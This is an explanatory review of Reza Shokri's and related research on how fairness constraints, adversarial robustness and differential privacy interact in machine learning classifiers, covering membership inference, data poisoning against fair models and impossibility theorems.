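# Reza Shokri on conflicts between fairness, robustness and privacy in machine learning

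## Shokri's claim and the terms needed to test it

Trustworthy machine learning is a branch of computer science that aims to build models that do more than predict accurately. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans may also want it to treat men and women alike (fairness), to keep working correctly when someone tampers with its data (robustness), and to reveal nothing about the individual customers whose records were used to train it (privacy). Researchers have mostly built separate methods for each goal. Reza Shokri, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, studies how the goals affect one another. He describes his group's work as analysing trade-offs between "pillars of trust" and resolving the conflicts with mathematical guarantees.

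The relevant papers date from 2019 to 2023. Almost all test small classifiers, such as decision trees, logistic regressions and modest neural networks, and none tests a model as large as today's.

### Fairness as a number

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that divides people into the groups an auditor compares. A subgroup is the set of people who share both the same value of a protected attribute and the same true label, such as women who repaid their loans.

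Most of the experiments use a definition of fairness that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed under the name equalized odds. It requires the same false positive rate (how often the model approves someone unqualified) and the same false negative rate (how often it rejects someone qualified) in every group. Exact equality is rare, so Chang and Shokri (2020), in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure the distance from it, which they call the fairness gap:

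$$\Delta = \max_{y,\,g,\,g'} \big|\Pr[M(X)\neq y \mid G=g, Y=y] - \Pr[M(X)\neq y \mid G=g', Y=y]\big|$$

Here M(X) is the model's prediction, Y is the true label and G is the group. A gap of 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is the worst value.

Suppose a model rejects 10 of 100 qualified applicants from group A and 8 of 20 from group B. The error rates are 0.10 and 0.40, a difference of 0.30. It also approves 5 of 50 unqualified applicants from A and 3 of 20 from B, for error rates of 0.10 and 0.15. The fairness gap is the larger difference, 0.30. The qualified applicants in group B are the disadvantaged subgroup (called "unprivileged" in the papers), the one whose error rate under an ordinary model most exceeds that of its counterpart in the other group. Because there are only 20 of them, changing one decision moves their error rate by 0.05, compared with 0.01 for qualified applicants in group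 A. A rule that keeps the two rates close therefore gives those 20 records a great deal of weight.

Demographic parity, an older and cruder requirement, is that every group must receive the favourable prediction at the same rate. The model above fails because it approves 95 of 150 applicants in A (63%) and 15 of 40 in B (38%). A model that never made a mistake would fail too, since it would approve 67% of A and 50% of B, but it would satisfy equalized odds, as a perfect model always does. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model, and that it lets a lender choose qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match.

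### Two ways to make a model fair

In these experiments, a fair model is one trained or adjusted to keep its fairness gap on the training data below a set limit. An unconstrained model is one trained for accuracy alone. A fair model in this sense can still have a large gap on new data. On synthetic records, Chang and Shokri reduced the training gap to 0.001, but the gap on new records was 0.275. That is smaller than the unconstrained model's 0.430 but still far from fair.

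The reductions approach, which Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, introduced, puts the constraint into training. The algorithm trains an ordinary classifier on weighted examples, checks which fairness conditions it breaks, raises the penalty on those, and trains again. In the loan example the cost of wrongly rejecting someone from group B goes up, and the next classifier fits those 20 people more closely. After many rounds the algorithm returns a mixture of the classifiers it has trained, and draws one at random for each prediction. Formally, it looks for a balance point of

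$$L(Q,\lambda) = \mathrm{err}(Q) + \lambda^{\top}\big(M\mu(Q) - c\big)$$

where Q is the mixture, err(Q) its error, μ(Q) its prediction rates in each group, M a matrix that turns those rates into fairness conditions, c the slack those conditions allow, and λ the penalties. One side of the procedure picks Q to make L small, the other picks λ to make it large, and training stops when neither can gain more than a small tolerance.

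Post-processing, the method of Hardt and colleagues, leaves the trained model unchanged and randomly overrides some of its predictions, with probabilities that depend on the prediction and the person's group. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision, four probabilities define the method, and a small linear program finds the four that equalize the error rates with the lowest expected loss. If every mistake in the loan example counts equally, the best solution leaves the predictions for group B unchanged and makes those for group A less accurate. It approves about 66% of the people in group A whom the model had approved and about 9% of those it had rejected, which gives both groups a false negative rate of 0.40 and a false positive rate of 0.15. Expected mistakes rise from 26 to 58.5 among 190 applicants.

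That is a toy case, but Chang and Shokri saw the same contrast on their synthetic records. The reductions approach raised training accuracy on the disadvantaged subgroup from 52.2% to 80.1%. Post-processing left it at 48.4% and equalized the two subgroups by lowering its counterpart's accuracy from 85.6% to 48.4%. Both models count as fair, but only the reductions approach made the model fit the disadvantaged subgroup better, a difference that matters for privacy.

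### Leakage as a number

Chang and Shokri define leakage through a game. An adversary chooses a record. A challenger draws a training set at random, flips a coin and, on heads, replaces one entry with that record. The challenger then trains a model, and the adversary uses the model's output to guess whether the record was inserted. A membership inference attack is a method for making that guess. The privacy risk is the attack's accuracy when members and non-members are equally likely, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 means complete exposure.

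A model's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is, tends to be lower on records from its training set, so the usual attack is to pick a threshold and label every record with a loss below it as a member. Chang and Shokri use a separate threshold for each subgroup and choose the thresholds using the training set, so their figures are for an attacker who knows more than most real ones. The attack exploits memorization, which is how much a model's loss on a record falls because that record was in its training data.

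A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. Differential privacy instead guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what a training algorithm outputs.

Several of the experiments use the COMPAS data, which come from records that the news organisation ProPublica published from its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool US courts have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Chang and Shokri's version covers 4,302 people with 11 features each, and they take race (white or non-white) or gender as the protected attribute. The data suit their argument that privacy and fairness "do not exist in isolation", because predictions should be equally accurate for defendants of different races, and knowing that someone is in the data reveals a criminal past. Reoffending is also hard to predict from these data. Chang and Shokri's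 unconstrained decision tree classified 60.1% of unseen records correctly. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found that classifiers on these data do little better than always predicting the more common label, so a flexible model has a lot of noise to memorize.

### Privacy against the other goals

Strobel and Shokri (2022) set out the general claim in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They examine how each of the other goals affects privacy by asking whether the usual way of reaching that goal makes a model depend more on individual records.

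They make their strongest claim about fairness, calling the trade-off "fundamental". Their evidence is Chang and Shokri's finding that fair models leak more about disadvantaged subgroups, and a theorem by Rachel Cummings and co-authors that no training algorithm can satisfy both the strictest form of differential privacy and exact equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that requires only equal false negative rates. "Fundamental" seems a little strong, because the theorem concerns exact fairness, while most of the fair models in the experiments allow a small gap. Chang and Shokri themselves also list several algorithms that provide some form of both differential privacy and group fairness, in one case with a large loss of accuracy.

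*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) provides the evidence on robustness against altered inputs. An adversarial example is an input with a change, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a model misclassify it. Defences train the model to give the same answer everywhere within a small distance of each training example, but this stability carries over poorly to new examples. One defended model for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered test images. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether an image was in the training data, by altering the image and checking whether the model stays confident.

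Song and colleagues ran such attacks against six defences. Three are empirical, meaning they train on simulated attacks. The other three are verifiable, meaning they compute a bound on the worst possible alteration and train against that bound. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack on each model. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training data | Undefended | Empirical defences | Verifiable defences |
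|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (portraits) | 55.9% | 64.1–68.8% | 64.5–76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 58.8–64.5% | 50.6–52.7% |
| CIFAR10 | 57.4% | 67.1–75.7% | not tested |
| CIFAR10, a fifth of the images | 71.5% | not tested | 72.7–78.5% (one defence, six settings) |

Their headline figure, a 4.5-fold increase, compares distances from 50% on Yale Face, which are about 26 points for the worst defence and about 6 for the undefended model. They also write that all six defences leak more than the undefended model, which is true on Yale Face. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the three verifiable defences leaked less, because those models had not fitted their own training data well. One of them got only 75% of its training images right. When they shrank the CIFAR10 training set until a verifiable defence could fit it, the extra leakage came back. So the leakage seems to come from close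 fitting, with robust training leaking when it produces a close fit that does not generalize.

The conflict may be avoidable. On Yale Face, adding a training term that helped robustness carry over to new images reduced attack accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, still well above the 55.9% for the undefended model. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict is fundamental, as did Strobel and Shokri three years later.

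Strobel and Shokri summarise an experiment by Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), which showed that some explanations of a model's predictions, those that mark which input features mattered, are enough for an attacker to tell members of the training data from non-members. Nobody knows whether every type of explanation has this flaw, and Strobel and Shokri also leave this question open.

Data poisoning means adding or choosing training records to damage the resulting model. Strobel and Shokri expect privacy and resistance to poisoning to align, because both require a training algorithm that is insensitive to small changes in the data. They express only "cautious optimism" because the two standards differ in detail. Differential privacy concerns the worst change to a single record, while robustness concerns restricted changes to a group of records.

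*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) also supports the point, by showing that someone who can poison a model can make it leak information about its training data. Its clearest example uses a classifier that labels a record by majority vote among its five nearest neighbours in the training data. To find out whether a particular record is in that data, the attacker adds four copies of it, two with the right label and two with the wrong one, plus a near-copy with the wrong label. If the real record is present, the vote is three to two for the right label. If it is absent, the near-copy joins the vote and the wrong label wins three to two. The attacker therefore needs only one query to tell whether the record is there. Adding many correctly labelled copies would not work, because the model would then be confident about the record whether or not the original was there.

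The effect also occurs in neural networks, though the result is less clear-cut. Adding eight poisoned images to the CIFAR10 training set, 0.02% of the data, raised an attacker's chance of recognising a chosen member image from 7% to 59%, while misidentifying only one non-member in a thousand. In a text experiment, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to extract a secret six-digit number from 9,018 to 230.

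These figures also show a weakness in the measure that the fairness papers use. An attack that identifies 7% of members with almost no false alarms has an average accuracy of about 0.53. That looks close to harmless on the privacy-risk scale, but the attacker is nearly certain about every person it identifies.

Strobel and Shokri organize their account around privacy, so it leaves out the conflict between fairness and robustness. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues had already found that fairness constraints make a model easier to poison. They suspected, but did not prove, that this trade-off might also be fundamental.

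### From trade-offs to auditing

Strobel and Shokri end by asking researchers for techniques that achieve privacy and the other goals together, "instead of looking at these problems separately". In *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (2023), Chang and Shokri study federated learning, in which parties train a model jointly but keep their data and share only model updates, which a server averages. They found that one party's bias can spread to the others through this joint training, and they call for audits of group fairness wherever it is used.

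An auditor can compute a fairness gap from predictions, labels and group membership without running any attacks, so the stronger claim that none of these goals can be audited alone is literally false. That claim is also an inference from the papers. The version worth testing is that a pass on one goal is weak evidence about the others, because whatever the developer did to pass may have changed them.

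Others have made nearly the same claim. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) considers five goals (fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and the honest reporting of uncertainty) and finds harmful interactions in both directions for every pair. Cresswell advises practitioners to measure the effect on all the other goals after any change meant to improve one, which is very close to the auditing claim. The survey supports this advice better than it supports Cresswell's view that harmful interactions are pervasive. Cresswell deliberately collected harmful cases and left out helpful ones, so the survey cannot show how often a change does harm. The general idea is older than Cresswell's paper. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) called for research on trade-offs among accuracy, privacy, robustness, fairness and similar properties. A separate work, *Trustworthy AI* (2021),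 reviewed "frictions" between such goals, including evidence that fairness and robustness to altered inputs can hinder each other in training.

The most recent evidence complicates Shokri's claim but strengthens the case for auditing fairness and privacy together. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) applied five fairness methods to variants of six datasets and attacked the resulting models in three ways, one of them taken from Chang and Shokri. They conclude that fairness and privacy are "not inherently in conflict". Whether a fairness method increases leakage depends on the method, the type of model and the size of the subgroup. Adding differential privacy reliably reduced leakage, but accuracy for some subgroups, often the underrepresented ones, fell to nearly random. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a fairness method increases leakage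 and has to measure both fairness and privacy for each subgroup, as Suleymanov and colleagues recommend.

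## Why fair models reveal more about disadvantaged groups

The evidence that fairness can reduce privacy comes mainly from a paper by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri. Chang, then Shokri's doctoral student, presented it in 2021 at PrivacyCon, a public research event held by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency.

Their explanation starts with a subgroup that is hard to predict, because it is small or because its records resemble records with the opposite label. An ordinary model gets many of these records wrong, since the extra mistakes barely affect its overall accuracy. Under equalized odds, the model must do as well on the subgroup's training records as on those of the corresponding subgroup in the other group. If it finds no general pattern, it can meet this requirement by memorizing individual records. Memorizing one applicant's record barely improves predictions for similar applicants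 outside the training data, so the loss drops for training records but stays high for new ones, and a membership inference attack exploits this difference.

Chang and Shokri define the privacy cost of fairness as the privacy risk of the fair model minus that of the unconstrained model. Their attacker knows each person's group and label, and uses a separate loss threshold for each subgroup to guess who was in the training data. In a badly predicted subgroup, people can have high losses whether or not they were in the training data, so a single threshold for the whole population may put nearly all of them on the same side. In the experiment described next, separate thresholds raised the attack's accuracy on the disadvantaged subgroup from 0.529 to 0.618 for the unconstrained model, and from 0.608 to 0.692 for the fair one.

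### The synthetic experiment

Chang and Shokri generated 2,500 records with two features each. One group has a fifth of the records, and only a tenth of those are labeled negative, so the smallest subgroup has about 50 records. Their features overlap heavily with those of the group's roughly 450 positive records, so an ordinary model makes few mistakes if it labels nearly every record in that region positive. The researchers trained small neural networks on half the data, including about 25 records from the subgroup, and repeated this for 30 random splits.

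The fairness constraint raised the subgroup's privacy risk from 0.618 to 0.692, while the risk for each of the other three subgroups changed by less than 0.01. In the companion runs mentioned earlier, training accuracy on the subgroup rose from 52.2% to 80.1%, but accuracy on new records rose only from 39.1% to 49.2%, so the difference between the two grew from 13 to 31 points. Someone who guessed "member" whenever the model was right, which requires no threshold, would have seen their accuracy rise from 0.57 to 0.65. Chang and Shokri also measured memorization directly, and in this subgroup it was about twice as high for the fair models.

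The fairness constraint increased privacy risk more when the subgroup was made smaller, and when its features were shifted so that the unconstrained model became more unfair. Tightening the constraint increased both memorization and privacy risk.

The best evidence for their explanation comes from changing the definition of fairness. Equal opportunity equalizes errors only on positive records, so it doesn't constrain errors on this negative subgroup, and the subgroup's risk barely changed (0.607 to 0.605). Equalizing false positive rates does constrain those errors, and the risk rose to 0.679, almost as much as under full equalized odds (0.683). Chang and Shokri describe the patterns as similar across definitions, which rather understates the result, since the training method was the same each time and the risk rose only when the constraint applied to the subgroup.

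The average risk in the subgroup rose by 0.069. One record's risk rose from 0.63 to 0.93, but this figure is less informative because the record is among 20 that the researchers picked for having the highest risk under the fair models.

### Real records

For the real data, they trained decision trees with a maximum depth of 10 and used the reductions approach to make them fair. The Law School data cover 16,672 students. The Bank data cover 24,391 customers, divided into those under 25 and those 25 or older. The table gives the privacy risk for the disadvantaged subgroup.

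| Data (protected attribute) | Subgroup's share of records | Unconstrained | Fair | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School (race) | 2.7% | 0.711 | 0.818 | 0.107 |
| Law School (gender) | 2.5% | 0.724 | 0.788 | 0.064 |
| COMPAS (race) | 15.6% | 0.611 | 0.648 | 0.037 |
| Bank (age) | 12.0% | 0.611 | 0.644 | 0.033 |
| COMPAS (gender) | 39.9% | 0.569 | 0.591 | 0.022 |

The subgroup that lost the most privacy gained almost no accuracy on new records. In the Law School dataset, split by race, its training accuracy rose from 43.4% to 54.3%, but its accuracy on new records rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%.

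The term "disadvantaged" can also mislead. It refers to the subgroup with the higher error rate, which in four of the five rows belongs to the larger of the two groups. In the Law School data split by race, it is the students with the rare negative label in the group that makes up 84% of the records, presumably white students. The model's mistakes mostly favour these students. Chang and Shokri call such subgroups "the ones for whom we need fair learning", which seems wrong in this case. A subgroup's size may matter more than whether it is disadvantaged. On the Bank data, the largest increase, from 0.645 to 0.707, was among under-25s with the positive label, who make up 0.7% of the records and are not the disadvantaged subgroup.

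The leak also depends on how much a model can memorize. On the Law School dataset grouped by race, the fairness constraint raised the disadvantaged subgroup's risk from 0.561 to 0.583 with trees of depth 5, and from 0.874 to 0.955 with trees of depth 15. The shallow trees could not fit the small subgroups well enough to memorize them. Instead, the constraint lowered their accuracy on new records in the counterpart subgroup from 33.4% to 13.3%, close to the disadvantaged subgroup's 13.1%.

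Unlike the other fairness methods Chang and Shokri tried, post-processing reduced the disadvantaged subgroup's risk, from 0.639 to 0.55 on the synthetic data. This happened because it equalized errors by making the counterpart's predictions worse. Chang and Shokri attribute the lower risk to underfitting, but part of the reduction may simply be because a post-processed model that returns only yes-or-no decisions gives an attacker less information than one that returns a graded score.

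### How much of the increase is due to fairness

Because Chang and Shokri chose their thresholds using the training set, the scores for tiny subgroups are too high. With 25 members and 25 non-members, the best threshold chosen afterwards would be right about 58% of the time on average even if the model leaked nothing, because some threshold nearly always separates 50 random scores better than chance. This calculation is not in the paper, but if they chose a new threshold for each trained model, it implies that the unconstrained network's 0.618 is close to what a model with no leakage would score. The inflation affects both models, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either score. The inflation is also much smaller in larger subgroups, at about 0.03 for the disadvantaged Law School subgroup, which has roughly 225 training records.

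A bigger problem, which Chang and Shokri do not address, is that the two models trained on real data differ in more than fairness. The unconstrained model is a single decision tree, while the reductions approach returns a mixture of classifiers, and mixtures of trees usually predict better than one tree. On COMPAS by race, the loosest constraint left a training fairness gap of 0.108, slightly worse than the single tree's 0.097. Fairness can therefore hardly explain why training accuracy rose from 72.4% to 79.4%, and accuracy on new records from 60.1% to 64.3%. Under the tightest constraint, the risk rose in all four subgroups, including one whose training accuracy had fallen from 92.3% to 85.7%, an increase that forced memorization does not explain.

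A cleaner comparison uses only the mixtures and tightens the constraint. On Law School by race, reducing the allowed gap from 0.1 to 0.001 raised the disadvantaged subgroup's risk from 0.777 to 0.818, an increase of 0.041, compared with 0.107 in the table. The 0.041 probably understates the effect, since the looser model was already somewhat constrained, but 0.107 is likely too high. The synthetic result is more reliable because the equal opportunity models serve as a control.

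### A reply from image classifiers

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite result in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*. They trained neural networks to tell whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, were smiling, with gender as the protected attribute and nine training photographs of one gender for every one of the other. Their main fairness method, which trains on blends of images from different groups, reduced the difference in error rates from 21.7 to 5.6 points and the accuracy of a standard membership attack from 0.598 to 0.532. The attack's accuracy was between 0.523 and 0.554 with four other methods, including one that constrains training.

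They explain that their networks were already confident about the training data before any fairness method was applied. The fairness methods lowered that confidence for the majority group, which made members look more like non-members. They argue that in Chang and Shokri's decision trees, the fairness method lowered the loss for both groups. That fits the concern about mixtures, but it doesn't explain Chang and Shokri's results on small neural networks.

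The two teams also measured attack accuracy differently. Tian and colleagues report one figure for the whole model, and most of their training records come from the majority group. Chang and Shokri report each subgroup separately. The overall figure can fall while the risk to a small subgroup rises, and Tian and colleagues do describe confidence falling for the majority and rising for the minority. Their results on photographs may therefore be compatible with Chang and Shokri's explanation. The results on COMPAS are harder to reconcile. Tian and colleagues found that attack accuracy fell from 0.541 to 0.536 in one setting and from 0.569 to 0.547 in another, whereas Chang and Shokri, using race, found an increase in every subgroup. Averaging cannot explain that disagreement, and the type of model is the more likely reason.

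*Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the finding and extends an attack introduced in the same team's earlier paper. The attacker needs outputs from both the biased model and the fair one that replaced it. They could get these by recording a service's predictions over time, or by reporting the bias and waiting for the company to fix it. The attacker then examines how each person's score changed.

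Combining both models' outputs improves membership inference only slightly, reaching 0.606 on CelebA compared with 0.598 against the biased model alone. It helps much more with attribute inference, which here means guessing a person's gender from the model's outputs. Accuracy was 0.565 with the biased model's outputs, 0.475 with the fair model's and 0.752 with both. This makes sense because a fairness method shifts the two groups' scores in different ways, so the shift reveals the group. The size of the leak varies a lot, however, and on FairFace, another set of face photographs, accuracy rose only from 0.519 to 0.534. Tian and colleagues also compare a pair of models with a single model, so some of the gain may come from having two outputs, which contain more information than one. Comparing two versions of a model that differ for a reason unrelated to fairness would show how much of the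 leak comes from fairness.

They suggest two defences. A company can release only the fair model's outputs, although this does not help if the attacker has already recorded the old model's outputs. It can also train with differential privacy, which reduced the combined attack's accuracy from 0.606 to 0.534 for membership and from 0.752 to 0.573 for gender.

### What privacy does to fairness

Differential privacy can also make models less fair. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, the network correctly classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s, whose number had not been cut. With differential privacy, accuracy fell to 77% on the 8s and 98% on the 2s.

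The cause is how the standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, limits each record's influence. Ordinary training computes a gradient for each record, the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the model's loss on it. The private version shrinks every gradient above a set size (clipping) and then adds random noise to the total. Records that the model predicts badly have large gradients, so clipping shrinks them the most. A batch of 256 images also contains only two or three 8s, too few to stand out from the noise. Accuracy on the 8s stayed at 93% with clipping or noise alone but fell to 77% with both. Training for longer did not close the gap.

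Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses of accuracy for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model still did well on reptiles, a relatively small class in a set of nature photographs.

This is the reverse of the mechanism Chang and Shokri describe, because a fairness constraint gives a few hard records more influence over the model, while differential privacy limits the influence of every record. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that the usual ways of helping a small group, such as repeating its records or giving them extra weight, cannot simply be added to private training because they invalidate the privacy calculation.

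Strobel and Shokri cite a theorem from *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) that no algorithm can guarantee both privacy and fairness if it must also meet a condition on accuracy. The condition is needed because a model that approves everyone is perfectly fair and reveals nothing. In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Sushant Agarwal (not the Agarwal of the reductions paper) found a gap in the proof. The classifier that was supposed to be unfair on a specially constructed population satisfies equal opportunity there. Agarwal then proved a stronger version that also covers approximate fairness and most common definitions of fairness.

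The proof is short. Pure differential privacy, the strictest form, requires that for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any classifier h,

$$\Pr[A(D)=h] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')=h]$$

where A is the training algorithm and ε sets the strength of the guarantee. If A can produce h from D, the left side is above zero, so the right side must be too, and A can also produce h from D′. A chain of small changes connects any dataset to any other, so A can produce h from every possible dataset. If A must always return a fair classifier, h therefore has to be fair for every possible population. But suppose h rejects some person in one group and approves some person in the other. Then there is a possible population in which everyone in each group looks like that person, and h rejects all the qualified people in one group and approves all those in the other. Only a classifier that gives everyone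 the same answer avoids this.

The first step of the proof fails under the usual relaxed form of differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right side of the inequality. The theorem also requires every classifier that the algorithm might return to be fair, and it allows any population. Agarwal mentions relaxing these last two conditions as open questions. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some populations, exact equal opportunity rules out doing better than a trivial classifier even without privacy.

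Privacy and fairness can coexist if the requirements are weaker. Cummings and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair, and *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (2024) offers similar guarantees for demographic parity. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) give two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equalized odds, but as Chang and Shokri note, these hide people's protected attributes but not whether they are in the data. Achieving both goals often reduces accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, show that giving up some overall accuracy can allow good fairness even under strict privacy.

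## How fairness constraints help someone who corrupts the training data

A fairness constraint gives the records in a small subgroup extra influence, which also helps anyone who can add their own records to the training data.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 clean records, including 400 qualified applicants from group A and 50 from group B. An attacker adds 100 group B records that are labeled "qualified" but have features like those of unqualified applicants. These now make up two thirds of the group B records labeled "qualified". A model trained for accuracy alone can get all 100 wrong and still be right on 91% of its training data. But its false negative rate is then 67% in group B and zero in group A, which violates equalized odds. To close the gap, the model must either approve people who look unqualified or reject about 267 of the 400 qualified applicants in group A. If the attacker had spread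 the same 100 records evenly over the population, error rates would have risen to about 9% everywhere, leaving no gap to close.

Chang and colleagues turned this idea into working attacks in 2020, in a paper that Shokri's own publication list gives only as a preprint.

### Two attackers and one objective

They consider two attackers, both of whom must take the features of every record they add from a pool of genuine records. In adversarial sampling, the attacker only chooses which of these records enter the training data. In adversarial labelling, the attacker can also flip their labels. Both attackers are modelled on a bank insider who cannot forge loan applications but can influence which past applications the bank keeps, or how it decides some of them.

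The attacker looks for the set of added records that solves

$$\max_{D_p}\;\min_{\theta}\;\left(\frac{L(\theta;\,D_c\cup D_p)}{n}+\lambda\,\Delta(\theta,\,D_c\cup D_p)\right)$$

where D_c is the clean data, with n records, D_p is the poison, θ is the model's parameters, L is the total training loss, Δ is the fairness gap and λ is the weight on that gap. The minimum represents the bank, which trains the best model it can. The maximum represents the attacker, who tries to leave it with no good option. A high value guarantees that a fair model will fit the poisoned training data badly. It does not guarantee errors on new data, since the bad fit might be confined to the poison, so that has to come from experiments.

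Solving this exactly is impractical, so the attacker builds the poison one record at a time, using a working model. The attacker scores each record in the pool by adding the working model's loss on it to a weighted fairness gap, calculated as if the whole poison budget consisted of copies of that record. The attacker then adds the highest-scoring record to the poison, updates the working model with one small training step, and repeats until the budget runs out.

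The attack has two versions. Algorithm 1 includes the fairness gap in the training step, so the working model approximates a fair one. Algorithm 2 leaves it out of that step, so fairness affects only the choice of records. When λ is zero, Algorithm 2 becomes an existing attack on unconstrained models, which Chang and colleagues use for comparison.

They also prove a bound on how far Algorithm 1 can fall short of the best possible poison. The shortfall is at most the average regret, which is how much worse the working models did per step than the best single model would have done on the same records. If the loss and the gap are both convex in the model's parameters, the average regret shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of added records. The real equalized odds gap is not convex, though, so they substitute a simpler one. The best possible poison is also defined by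 a simplified version of the objective above, not by damage on new data. The bound doesn't cover Algorithm 2, which did the most harm on COMPAS.

### The COMPAS experiment

The table shows how logistic regression models performed on clean test data before and after adversarial sampling, averaged over 100 runs. The clean training set had about 2,110 COMPAS records, and the attacker added 10%, or about 211. Chang and colleagues used the reductions approach to produce the fair models with limits of 0.1 and 0.01 on the training gap, and post-processing for those with a limit of 0. They attacked the fair models with Algorithm 2, weighting the gap 100 times as heavily as the loss, and the unconstrained model with the attack designed for it.

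| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fairness gap before | Fairness gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 93.7% | 87.6% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Fair, limit 0.1 | 94.0% | 80.6% | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Fair, limit 0.01 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Fair, limit 0 | 87.4% | 71.6% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The stricter the limit on the training data, the larger the gap on the test data after the attack.

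Part of the difference might come from using different attacks on different models. But the fair models also lost more accuracy when the attack designed for unconstrained models was used on all four. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points for the unconstrained model and by 12.5, 15.5 and 16.6 points for the fair ones, in order of strictness. Even records drawn at random from the pool lowered accuracy by about 4 points for the model with a limit of 0.01, but not at all for the unconstrained model.

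Most of the poison from Algorithm 2 landed in the smallest subgroup, people in the smaller racial group with the positive label. This subgroup makes up 7.2% of the clean training data, or about 152 records. If all 211 poison records had landed there, they would have made up 58% of the subgroup, close to the share in the bank example. The unconstrained models matched the labels on almost none of the poison records, in effect ignoring them. The fair models with a limit of 0.01 matched about 20%, and nearly 40% when the attacker doubled the amount of poison. At that doubled amount, the fair models were barely more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

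The majority group lost the most accuracy in the fair models, while the minority lost the most in the unconstrained models. A linear model cannot easily fit the poisoned data, so it is easier to equalize errors by making more mistakes on the majority's positive records. Post-processing equalized errors this way, and its accuracy on the poisoned data hardly changed while its accuracy on the clean data fell sharply.

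This probably explains the large test gaps too. In training, the two error rates match only because so many of the small subgroup's records are poisoned. The test data contain no poisoned records, so the small subgroup's error rate drops while the majority's stays high. If the model gets nearly 60% of the majority's positive records wrong, the test gap should be around 0.5, and the measured gap under post-processing was 0.53. Chang and colleagues say that attacked fair models can become more discriminatory than unconstrained ones. That is right by their measure, but if this explanation is correct, the discrimination is mostly against the majority.

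### Which records the attacker was adding

The weakest part of the experiment is the data preparation. Logistic regression classifies only about 67% of the original COMPAS records correctly, which leaves little accuracy for an attacker to reduce. Chang and colleagues therefore trained a model on all 5,278 records and removed the 40% with the highest loss, which they call hard examples. Logistic regression reached 94% accuracy on the rest. The hard examples went into the attacker's pool, where they make up 80% of the records.

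The subgroup targeted by the sampling attack makes up about 17% of the original data but only 7% of the cleaned training data, because the cleaning removed most of its members. The attacker is therefore largely putting back real people the researchers had removed. The researchers cleaned the test data in the same way, so a model that gives these people weight loses accuracy on the test, and its better predictions for them aren't counted. The damage might look quite different on a test set that represented the whole population.

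Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, provides a partial check, with gender as the protected attribute. Chang and colleagues removed only 10% of the records, and hard examples make up about 18% of the pool. The sampling attacks were much weaker. For the model with a limit of 0.01, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 91.7% at worst, and the gap rose from 0.04 to 0.12 at most. Flipping labels reduced accuracy to 80.9%, about the same as always predicting one class. On COMPAS, flipping labels had made little difference (71.0% compared with 73.1%), presumably because the pool was already full of records that looked mislabelled.

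The attacker in these experiments also knows the clean training data, the type of model, its settings and the fairness constraint, which few outsiders would. The models are linear. A more flexible model might satisfy the constraint by memorizing the poisoned data, leaving its predictions for the majority mostly unchanged. The attack would then do less damage to accuracy but probably more to privacy, though Chang and colleagues did not test this.

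### Is the conflict fundamental?

Later theory partly supports Chang and colleagues' suspicion that the trade-off is fundamental. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) proved lower bounds for a stronger attacker, who controls each training record with probability α and can replace the controlled records with anything.

Their first theorem concerns demographic parity. Let P₀ be the smaller group's share of the population. For some sets of classifiers, whatever the learning algorithm, the attacker can with probability at least one half force it to return a classifier whose error rate and fairness gap exceed those of a better classifier in the same set by at least

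$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\alpha}{2P_0(1-P_0)(1-\alpha)}$$

respectively, with a cap on both when the group is very small. If the attacker controls 1% of the data and the smaller group is 5% of the population, that means 1 extra point of error and a fairness gap 0.11 larger. A second theorem gives a similar result for equal opportunity. What matters there is the share of the population that is both qualified and in the group with fewer qualified people. Neither theorem covers equalized odds.

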